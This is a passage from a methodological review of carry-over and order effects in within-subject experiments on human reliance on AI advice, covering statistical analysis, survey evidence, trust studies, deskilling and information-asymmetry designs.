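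Freeman identified this problem in 1989, in *The performance of the two-stage analysis of two-treatment, two-period crossover trials*. The carry-over test result is highly correlated with the first-period estimate, so the procedure finds false effects more often than its stated error rate even when there is no gap, and much more often when there is one. Freeman concluded that the procedure was too misleading for practical use. The variances that Liu and Zhang report for the welfare experiment imply a correlation of about −0.89 between the estimated gap and the first-period estimate.

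Freeman's calculations assumed normally distributed scores and groups of equal size. Liu and Zhang extended them to other cases and calculated how often a nominal 95% confidence interval from the two-step procedure would contain the true effect. With the welfare experiment's sample and variances, the interval would contain it 92.4% of the time if there were no gap, but only 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points. Moderate gaps like this one lower the percentage most, because a gap of 0.19 shifts the pooled estimate by nearly three of its standard errors, yet the test usually misses it. The test would usually detect a much larger gap, and the researcher would then use only the first period's data.

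Increasing the sample size can lower coverage before raising it. In simulations based on a gap of −0.119 from a later experiment, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew, then recovered once the test detected the gap nearly every time. By then the researcher was almost always using the first period alone, and had lost the precision that the second period was meant to add.

Always pooling isn't safe in large samples either. For any fixed nonzero gap δ, the interval shrinks around τ + δ/2 as the sample grows, so in a large enough experiment it almost never contains τ.

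Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, found the procedure still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper criticized it, and used a simple simulation to show again why researchers should avoid it. In experiments on AI advice, a sentence such as "we found no significant order effect" is therefore weak support for pooling. The same is true of order checks in crossover studies with radiologists.

### A better analysis

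Liu and Zhang recommend deciding whether to pool on other grounds, and estimating everything from one regression:

score = β0 + β1·E + β2·P + β3·E·P + error

Each participant contributes two rows of data, one per block. E is 1 in the block with explanations and 0 in the other, and P is 1 in the second block and 0 in the first. The coefficient β1 is the first-block effect, and β3 is the estimated gap. In the reliance example, β0 is 30, β1 is 10, β2 is 6 and β3 is −6, so the pooled estimate, β1 + β3/2, is 10 − 3 = 7.

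When the blocks are coded 0 and 1, the coefficient that statistical software prints for the explanation, β1, is the effect in the first block only. Researchers can easily misreport it as the pooled effect. Coding the blocks as −½ and +½ avoids this mistake, because the coefficient on E is then the pooled estimate.

The researcher must also cluster the standard errors by person to allow for correlation between each participant's two rows. In the welfare experiment, treating all the rows as independent would give a standard error of about 0.048 for the pooled effect instead of 0.033, losing much of the precision gained from a within-subject design. It would also understate the standard error of the estimated gap, giving about 0.097 instead of 0.120.

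The regression does not remove the bias from a gap. For that, the researcher has to argue from the design that average carry-over should be about equal in the two orders, and then show how far the conclusion depends on it. Liu and Zhang propose a sensitivity value for this purpose. If the gap were some number *g*, the corrected effect would be the pooled estimate minus *g*/2. The corrected effect stops being significant at the 5% level when it falls to 1.96 standard errors. Solving for *g* and dividing by the pooled estimate gives

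sensitivity value = 2(1 − 1.96/|*t*|)

where *t* is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. For *t* = 6 the value is 2(1 − 0.327), or 1.35. If the pooled estimate is 7 points, the gap would have to be at least 9.4 points in the same direction to remove significance. The effect would then be 2.3 points in the first block and 11.7 in the second.

For *t* = 2.5 the value is only 0.43, so a barely significant result is fragile. As *t* grows, the value approaches 2, because the true effect would be zero if the gap were twice the pooled estimate.

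In the reliance example, the gap is negative and the estimate is positive, so correcting for the gap raises the effect from 7 to 10. Carry-over in this direction makes a significant finding conservative. But the sensitivity value concerns only the sign of an effect, so a result that passes easily can still be badly wrong about the size.

Liu and Zhang write that a pooled estimate needs this defence only when it is significant, but in research on AI advice a null result needs it too, because "explanations made no difference to reliance" can be the main finding. Suppose the pooled effect is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is not significant. If the gap were −4, the corrected effect would be 4 points and clearly significant. A researcher who reports no effect should therefore say how large a gap in the opposite direction could have hidden one.

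Publishing the average for each condition in each block would let readers do much of this themselves, but many researchers don't provide enough data for it. Liu and Zhang examined 33 papers that presented their experiments as within-subject. In 14, every participant had the same first condition. For 11 of the other 19, Liu and Zhang could not reconstruct a comparison between two orders, most often because usable data were missing, such as a record of which condition each person had first.

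### How large the gap is in survey experiments

Clifford and colleagues made the most influential recent case for measuring people more than once. Survey researchers had avoided doing so because they feared that participants would try to be consistent with their earlier answers or guess the purpose of the study. Across six studies, Clifford and colleagues found that repeated measurement produced similar effects to measuring each person once, with much better precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher would need around 1,000 people with single measurements and between 200 and 600 with repeated ones. However, only one of the six studies gave each person both conditions. The others asked the same question before and after a single treatment.

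Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found some bias in a much larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six classic experiments on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Every participant took part in all six, with a single measurement in two chosen at random and repeated measurements in the other four. Randomising the design let them compare the effects that each design produced. Repeated measurement reduced the estimated effect by 20.0% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%) and roughly halved the standard errors.

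The 20% figure combines two designs. For the three within-subject experiments alone, the reduction was 14.9% and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.153). Seven of the nine results (three experiments on three panels) showed a reduction. The main exception was a question about opening a clinic for opioid addiction near people's homes, where the effect in one panel was 76% larger with repeated measurement. Without that result, the average reduction was 22.7%, but there is no good reason to drop it after the fact. The within-subject evidence therefore suggests that repeated measurement shrinks the effect, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

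Pooling adds only half the gap to the estimate, so an estimate that is 14.9% too small implies a gap of about −30% of the true effect, or −35% of the smaller pooled estimate. Liu and Zhang calculated the gap for the same experiments by comparing the first and second periods, and also got an average of −35% of the pooled estimate.

They did the same for seven other papers, including one by Clifford and colleagues. Across the eight papers, the absolute gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, while the gap needed to make the estimate non-significant averaged 1.17 times the estimate. The average gap was negative in five of the papers, as it would be if people kept part of the first condition's effect.

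The comparison is fairly reassuring about the direction of these effects. The estimated gaps are noisy, and ignoring their signs makes the average positive even if every true gap is zero, so 0.35 may overstate the typical gap. But the comparison may also understate the problem, because Liu and Zhang included only significant pooled estimates, which excludes any experiment where carry-over had eliminated the effect. One paper's result was also less secure than the averages suggest. It had 24 people per comparison and an average gap of 0.52 times the estimate. That gap was negative, so correcting for it would strengthen the result, but a positive gap of only 0.43 times the estimate would have made the result non-significant.

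Carry-over doesn't always shrink effects. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tested whether people stick to their first answer or use a second question to revise it. Its two survey experiments supported revision, which predicts larger effects with repeated measurement.

It is unclear why effects shrank in the replication. Among people whose answers changed between the two measurements, half told Jordan and colleagues that their view had stayed the same. The effect shrank by 54% among people who described their own change accurately and by only 2% among the rest. This pattern would be expected if people who remember their first answer try to stick to it. But the treatment itself made people less likely to describe their change accurately, so the two groups were not randomised, and Jordan and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

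Spacing the questions out did not help either. The amount of other material between the two measurements was randomized, and each additional item made the reduction very slightly larger, by about 1.4% of the average effect. This suggests that a few minutes of filler is a poor washout, but most participants finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from waiting days or weeks.

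Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement in most cases. They simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that repetition shrinks the effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 people, repeated measurement reduced the average error from 0.079 to 0.052 and raised the chance of detecting the effect from 52% to 89%. With about 1,600 people, the average errors were nearly equal. A researcher who has a large sample, expects a strong effect and cares about its exact size may therefore do better with single measurements. The version published in 2026, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports the same consistent shrinkage and largely keeps the recommendation.

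### From survey questions to AI advice

The average gap of 0.35 is a poor guide to how much people carry over from one AI to another, because all of these estimates come from survey experiments that did not measure reliance on an AI. Someone who answers a question about "welfare" and later one about "assistance to the poor" has little chance to learn anything in between. A participant in a reliance experiment may make dozens of decisions with an AI, see some of its mistakes and get better at the task.

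The gap could be much larger if people carried their opinion of the first AI over completely. Suppose that, after some cases to judge it by, they follow an accurate AI in 60% of disagreements and an inaccurate one in 40%. With complete carry-over, those who start with the accurate AI follow both in 60% of disagreements, and those who start with the inaccurate one follow both in 40%. The difference between the accurate and inaccurate AI is then 20 points in the first block and −20 in the second. The gap is −40 and the pooled estimate is zero, even though accuracy affects reliance and the order is perfectly counterbalanced. Real participants will presumably revise their opinion when they meet the second AI, but if they revised it only halfway, the pooled estimate would still be 10 points instead of 20.

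The gap should be smaller when both conditions use the same AI and differ only in how the screen presents its advice. People then learn about the AI's accuracy whichever condition comes first, so that part of the carry-over cancels. It does not cancel in a comparison between working with an AI and working alone, because people can learn about the AI in only one of the two conditions.

A researcher can also give everyone the same first block, such as working alone, and randomly assign people to different kinds of advice in the second. Everyone then has the same history, so there is no difference between orders to account for, and the first block still measures each person's skill. But the shared history can still change the effect. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues asked a question before and after a single treatment, asking it beforehand reduced the effect by 21.0% (*p*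 = 0.003). People who have already decided a block of cases alone may likewise respond less to advice than people who have the AI from the start.

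## Experiments on how earlier exposure to AI changes later reliance

The size of the carry-over gap in a reliance experiment depends on what people take from the first condition into the second. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to groups with different experiences, then comparing the groups in the same situation.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In their main task, participants predicted business students' performance, as a percentile among their classmates, from eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

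In the first of five studies, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true answers, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten new students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. The published tests, which compare people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who saw none of the model's, imply a correlation between seeing the model perform and rejecting it of 0.38 in the first study and 0.12, 0.15 and 0.23 in three later ones. Across the studies, 83% of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Among these people alone,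 aversion to the model was still significant in three of the four comparisons.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because its forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, and guessing 50 for every student would be off by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. But the participants' own forecasts were off by 27, so they had no good reason to prefer their own. Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, perhaps because their participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

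Whether this carry-over is equal in both orders depends on the comparison. In one of the later studies, participants chose between the model and another person. People who had seen only the person's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the control group. People who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the person at 3.01, compared with 3.11. Neither difference was significant, so an experiment that compares advice from an algorithm with advice from a person might have only a small difference in carry-over between the two orders. The risk of unequal carry-over is higher when an experiment compares two algorithms, because people may trust the better one less after seeing the worse one's mistakes.

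### Meeting strengths or weaknesses first

Experiments can also vary the order in which people see the same AI successes and failures. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), students checked whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, using a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. Four rules involved things the tool recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half of the 110 students in the analysis started with the rules the tool handled reliably, and the rest ended with them.

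Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer errors over the whole task. Order accounted for about 6% of the variance in errors (partial η² = 0.058), a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. These students also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at (partial η² = 0.056). Showing explanations of the tool's answers changed neither result.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors among students who saw the tool's strengths first to over-reliance, but their evidence is indirect. These students reported using the explanations more, yet order had no detectable effect on how many searches people ran. The test of reported use also treated three ratings from each student as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Fatigue could also have contributed to the errors, because the rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses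 came at the end for these students.

If a good start raises later reliance and a bad start lowers it, the carry-over gap in a crossover will be especially large. The gap may also vary with expertise. In an earlier experiment that Nourani and colleagues describe, people who knew the topic continued to trust the system less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system.

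*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects in a larger experiment. It showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box marking where an image classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, and 60% of its boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

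The researchers measured agreement as the share of the AI's box that the participant's final box covered. Order had the clearest effect when the AI's box was wrong and the image was difficult. In those cases, agreement averaged 0.19 among people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups. Ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, ranging from 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7.

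However, participants relied little on wrong boxes, so the order could not reduce that reliance by much. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the correct area, so a person who corrected every one perfectly would still have an agreement score of 0.125. Early errors reduced agreement above that baseline from about 0.115 to 0.065, which is a large fall in proportion but a small one in absolute terms. The result might differ in a task where people cannot easily see the right answer themselves.

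### Accuracy that changes between sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In every session, participants looked for two houses that met a list of requirements. They could search by hand or ask an AI for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements before submitting it. Within a session, the AI's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight possible sequences of correct and incorrect sessions, with 24 to 26 people in each.

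In the first two sessions, two groups switch between an accurate and an inaccurate AI, in opposite orders, and each of the other two groups stays in one condition. This four-group design can separate carry-over from an effect that changes with time. The table shows how often people submitted a suggestion once they had opened it. The figures are simple averages of the rates that Tolmeijer and colleagues published.

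| AI in sessions one and two | Submitted in session one | Submitted in session two |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, then inaccurate | 51% | 37% |
| Inaccurate, then accurate | 14% | 58% |
| Inaccurate in both | 8% | 9% |
| Accurate in both | 52% | 60% |

In the second session, people submitted the AI's wrong suggestions 37% of the time if it had been accurate two days earlier, and 9% of the time if it had not. After an inaccurate first session, people submitted its right suggestions 58% of the time, almost as often as those who had received accurate advice from the start. The carry-over was therefore mostly over-reliance after an accurate first session.

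In the two crossover groups alone, the effect of accuracy is 37 points in the first session and 21 in the second. Because of this 16-point drop, pooling the sessions gives an estimate of 29 points instead of 37. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because each percentage in the table comes from only 50 to 80 decisions and the drop is at most about 1.5 times its standard error. The difference between 37% and 9% is harder to attribute to chance.

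This over-reliance did not recur in the third session. People who had just seen accurate suggestions in the second session submitted wrong ones only 6% to 11% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to check them by then.

Tolmeijer and colleagues focus on trust, which they measured by questionnaire after each session. When only one session was accurate, average trust over the three sessions was higher if the accurate session came first than if it came last (*p* = 0.013). They take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But the average could be higher after a good start even if first impressions have no special effect. If trust always equalled the share of sessions so far in which the AI was accurate, it would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3 with the accurate session first (an average of 0.61), and 0, 0 and 1/3 with the accurate session last (an average of 0.11). The same rule predicts an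 equally large difference between the orders when two sessions are accurate, but the researchers found no significant difference in that case.

Behaviour in the third session better supports a first-impression effect. Among people who received accurate advice in that session, those whose first session had been accurate submitted it 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. The accuracy of the second session made almost no difference (75% against 76%). These figures also come from small groups, and Tolmeijer and colleagues did not test this comparison.

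The trust scores also suggest that two days is too short a washout. In the group with one inaccurate session followed by two accurate ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although the advice was equally good in both. The first session may still have been lowering trust two days later. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest instead that people trusted the AI more because it seemed to be improving.

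Pesenti and colleagues found no such persistence in a second experiment. They split 354 people into three groups, for whom the fictitious classifier was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session. They then told everyone that the model was being updated with users' feedback, waited five seconds, and gave all three groups an identical second session. Agreement with the classifier was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the first session. In the second it was nearly equal, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, so any carry-over differed little between the groups.

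The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when told that a model has changed. If so, telling participants that the second block uses a different system could reduce carry-over more than waiting several days between blocks. The experiment doesn't show this, because every group heard about the update and the faces were visible enough for most people to judge the boxes directly.

The advisers in these experiments were a statistical model, a video search tool, a house finder and an invented classifier. People who use a chatbot every day already have an impression of it before the first trial, so a few early errors by a language model might change their reliance less. They might also carry that impression into every condition, which would make carry-over within the experiment more equal.

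### Judging before or after seeing the advice

The order of steps within a single case also matters. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers.

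When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a judgment before seeing it. Each figure had a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the one-sided *p*-value was 0.07, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

A sharper test uses the AI's threshold for flagging a finding. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score reached 60%. Findings just below and just above 60% are about equally likely to be real according to the AI, so a jump in reports at that threshold shows the triangle's influence. The estimated jump was 24 points for radiologists who saw the AI first and 11 points for those who judged first (*p* < 0.01 for the difference).

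Radiologists who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, and about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. This made them less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were 94% accurate when the AI was right and 66% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for the group that saw the AI from the start. Overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

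If answering before seeing the advice makes people stick to their answer, the many experiments that require a first answer may underestimate how much people rely on advice shown from the start.

Fogliato and colleagues used different radiologists for the two procedures. A within-subject version could easily have unequal carry-over. Radiologists who spent a session committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice might keep forming their own opinion first, even when the advice is already visible. Those who started with the advice visible may not develop an equally strong opposite habit. Pooling the two orders would then understate the difference between the procedures.

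Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, did make the comparison within subjects. Their participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer from the start in half of the blocks and could press a key to see it in the other half.

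People asked for the advice on only 26.5% of the pairs, and usually followed it when they did. On pairs that the AI got right, the odds of a correct decision were 13% lower with advice on demand (*p* = 0.049). On pairs that the AI got wrong, people did somewhat better with advice on demand, but the difference was not significant. Overall accuracy was about the same. In a second experiment with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, and people could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. Those who asked for the score were less likely to follow the AI, probably because they asked when they already doubted its answer.

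Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. Their first experiment partly supports this, since people more often failed to benefit from correct advice. Their last experiment fits the conclusion less well. In one block, its 86 participants saw the AI's answer from the start. In another, they answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The percentages below are shares of all decisions in each block.

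| Type of error | Advice from the start | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person wrong, AI wrong, advice seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Person wrong, AI wrong, advice not seen | none | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Over-reliance fell from 2.12% to 0.90% partly because it was counted differently in the two conditions. The 2.12%, measured with advice visible from the start, includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. When advice appears only after a disagreement (selective advice), those people never see it, and the researchers count them separately. Including them raises the 0.90% to 2.82%, so people shared the AI's mistakes slightly more often under selective advice. Under-reliance also fell, from 5.58% to 4.01%.

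People rejected 41% of the correct advice they saw in the selective block, but this is not by itself evidence of severe under-reliance, because they saw correct advice only on pairs they had already answered wrongly. With advice from the start, most correct advice agrees with what the person would have said anyway, so it is easy to accept. The two rejection rates are therefore not comparable.

The selective block could also have a strong carry-over effect. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements that triggered its advice, compared with 92.5% of all pairs. Even without feedback, participants who see the AI's advice only when it contradicts them may think less of the AI in the next block. The experiment had three conditions (the third was work without AI) but used only three orders, too few for each condition to follow every other condition equally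 often. Kokje and colleagues counterbalanced the order but reported no estimate of carry-over alongside their main results.

### When the AI changes people's skill

A change in skill is more of a problem for within-subject designs than a change in opinion about the AI. New evidence can change an opinion again, but people take a change in skill into every later condition, including work without the AI.

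The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The study included only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It compared the adenoma detection rate in the two periods. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports the study's figures.

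The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by beginners failing to learn the task properly.

The study was observational and everyone went through the two periods in the same order, so other changes over time could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible causes, and notes that the data cover short periods in a single country. For example, if patients examined without AI in the second period had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would fall even if doctors had lost no skill. A 2026 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive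 Colonoscopy*, also urges caution, but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches the interval calculated by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them. If some doctors changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is greater.

Suppose nevertheless that the whole drop was a loss of skill, and that the same loss occurred in a crossover between working with AI and working alone. Doctors who started with the AI would do 6 points worse when working alone afterwards, while those who started alone would have no such loss. The carry-over gap would be +6, and the pooled estimate would overstate the benefit of the AI by 3 points, because using the AI first had made some of the doctors worse at working alone.

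The bias reverses if doctors learn from the AI and work better alone afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) designed a prospective trial to examine both possibilities in doctors with different levels of experience, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

A washout removes neither bias, because someone who has learned to recognise a subtle polyp doesn't lose that skill in a week, and someone who has stopped searching carefully may need practice to recover the habit. Three months of routine use is far more exposure than an hour in a laboratory, so a typical experiment is unlikely to cause losses this large. Learning is a more realistic concern in such experiments, especially when participants see the right answers.

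### Giving each person only one condition

Some researchers avoid the problem by using a between-subject design. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) chose one explicitly to avoid carry-over and learning, reasoning that people adjust their trust to past performance. They also cite Han and Ko (2025), in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it.

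The 157 participants played students planning a timetable with a human adviser. In three of the six conditions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course choice. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or was alerted by an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

The adviser's mistake reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to use the same adviser again, even though the mistake was always corrected. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. Neither the presence of an AI nor its type significantly affected how much trust in the adviser fell.

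In a crossover, this loss of trust would probably have produced unequal carry-over. Participants who saw the adviser make a mistake in the first round would have brought their doubts into an error-free second round. Those who started with the error-free round might have been more forgiving of a later mistake, or more disappointed by it, but there is no reason to expect this effect to be the same size as the first. Using a different adviser in each round would have reduced the problem but not removed it, since people may also form a view of advisers in general.

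Showing each person only one condition gave Kim and colleagues this protection but made their estimates less precise. Each of the six conditions had about 26 people, and they acknowledge that they could have missed smaller differences in how the AI's involvement changed the effect of a mistake. They also note that this design cannot show how people's trust would change over repeated encounters.

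## Designing conditions in which human and AI know the same or different things

A doctor who has examined a patient has good reason to follow an AI's reading of the scan less closely than a doctor who has seen only the scan. A researcher who ignores this difference in information may mistake the first doctor's lower reliance for a loss of trust. Researchers therefore need to control what the human and the AI each know, as well as the order of conditions.

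### Four information conditions

Suppose people estimate house prices with help from an AI. Under equal information, both base their estimates on the same facts, such as the house's size and number of bedrooms. The human has more information if they also see a photograph that the AI does not use. The AI has more information if it also uses the prices of recent sales nearby. If the human has the photograph and the AI has the sale prices, each has information the other lacks. The photograph counts as private information if it helps to predict the price.

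*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in information from differences in capability. A person and an AI with the same information may still differ in accuracy because they process it differently. For example, a radiologist and an AI may disagree about the same X-ray.

Equal information is hard to guarantee because people bring outside knowledge with them. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) used real house sales from Ames, Iowa, but told participants only that the houses were in one US town and had sold at around the same time. If participants had been told the town's name, anyone who knew the Ames market would have had private information about every house.

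### Withholding facts from the AI or from the human

A researcher can give the human an advantage by withholding facts from the AI. Holstein and colleagues showed 664 people eight facts about each house but trained their model on only five. The three missing facts were the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. The model was 69.77% accurate, compared with 80.63% for a version with all eight facts.

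A fact withheld from the AI is useful to the human only if it adds to what the AI already has. The type of heating predicted prices well on its own, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.80 points, because the other facts provided most of the same information. Adding the rating of materials raised accuracy by 6.23 points. Participants could also learn little about heating from practice, because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type.

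A researcher can give the AI the advantage by withholding facts from the human or making them unusable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, showed participants six facts about each house but relabelled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. One AI used all six facts, and another used only the four that people could interpret.

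Hemmer and colleagues kept the AI the same and varied what people saw. Their AI never used photographs of the houses, and only half the participants saw them. Both groups therefore received identical advice. The advice would differ if a researcher instead trained one AI with a fact and another without it.

In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers created several information conditions within one task. Participants saw a jar from one of five angles and estimated the number of objects in it, then received an estimate from an adviser who had seen the jar from the same angle or a different one. Upright cylinders are easy to count from above, but the depth of a pile of disks is impossible to see from there, so the better view depends on the objects. The researchers counterbalanced the pairs of views. They told some participants that the adviser was an AI, although all the advice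 came from people in an earlier experiment.

### Invented tasks and real cases

In an invented task, the researcher writes the formula that produces the right answers. For example, a garden might add $30,000 to the price of a house, and half the houses might have one. An AI without data on which houses have gardens does best by adding $15,000 to every estimate, so its estimates are $15,000 too low for houses with gardens and $15,000 too high for the rest. The researcher then knows exactly how a participant who can see whether a house has a garden should correct the advice.

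With real cases, the researcher has to estimate how much each fact improves people's predictions. Hemmer and colleagues showed that their photographs were useful, because people working alone were off by $200,510 on average with them and $251,282 without them. This difference measures how much the photographs helped people, who may not have used all the information in them. However, real cases let people use ordinary knowledge. In an invented task, they must first learn the formula, and someone who ignores the garden may not have learned how much it adds to the price.

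In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. For example, if the forecast made taking an umbrella the better choice, it was still the right decision even if the day stays dry. Of the 39 recent studies they found that drew conclusions about flaws in AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In an experiment with private information, participants need to know how the facts relate to the answer, how reliable the AI is and how the researcher will score them.

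### How much weight the advice deserves

Suppose the human's first estimate and the AI's advice are both right on average, with errors that have standard deviations of *h* and *a*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is high when the two tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. If the human gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the final error is

(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

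Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

best weight = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on forecasting, traces this way of weighting two estimates to Bates and Granger in 1969. The best weight on the AI's estimate is the covariance between the human's error and the disagreement between the two estimates, divided by the variance of that disagreement. It is therefore the share of a disagreement that is, on average, due to the human's error.

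In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) help explain where *h*, *a* and *r* come from. They treat the human and the AI as averaging clues from a common pool, each clue with its own independent error. In the table below, every clue has an error of 3, so the average of nine clues has an error of 1. "Noisier" means the human also makes random slips with a variance of 3.

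| Condition | AI's clues | Human's clues | *h* | *a* | *r* | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal information, human noisier | 1–9 | 1–9 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI knows more | 1–9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Each has separate information | 1–9 | 10–18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human knows more | 1–9 | 1–18 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Human knows more but is noisier | 1–9 | 1–18 | 1.87 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

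With equal information and a noisier human, the best weight on the advice is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 − 2), or 1. The human's own estimate would add only error, so the human should adopt the advice every time. When the human's estimate rests on independent private information and is as accurate as the AI's, the best weight is (1 − 0)/(1 + 1 − 0), or 0.5.

Someone who went through both conditions should therefore lower the weight they give the advice from 1 to 0.5, even though the AI is equally accurate in both and they need not think any less of it. A person who kept adopting the advice fully would be relying on it too much.

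Private information does not always justify such a large fall. In the last two rows of the table, the human has all of the AI's clues and nine more. The right weight on the advice is zero if the human combines the clues perfectly, but 0.86 if the human is as noisy as in the first row. A researcher therefore cannot work out the right level of reliance just by listing who knows what.

The weight also doesn't distinguish the first two conditions. When the AI knows more, it is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1 − 2), which is again 1, because in both conditions the human's error equals the AI's error plus something unrelated to it. This extra error comes from slips under equal information and from missing clues when the AI knows more. The researcher could tell the two conditions apart by giving people the missing clues and checking whether they become more accurate on their own.

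People may mistakenly treat the advice as independent of what they already know, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. This amounts to setting *r* to zero in the formula. Under equal information with a noisier human, the weight on the advice would then be 0.8 instead of 1, so the person would rely on it too little. When the human knows more and makes no slips, the weight would be 0.33 instead of 0. Because the person would count the shared clues twice, the variance of their error would rise from 0.50 without the advice to 0.56 with it.

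The same reasoning applies to yes/no decisions. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if both relied on the same scan and always made the same errors, the probability would stay at 6.5%.

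### When a single weight is not enough

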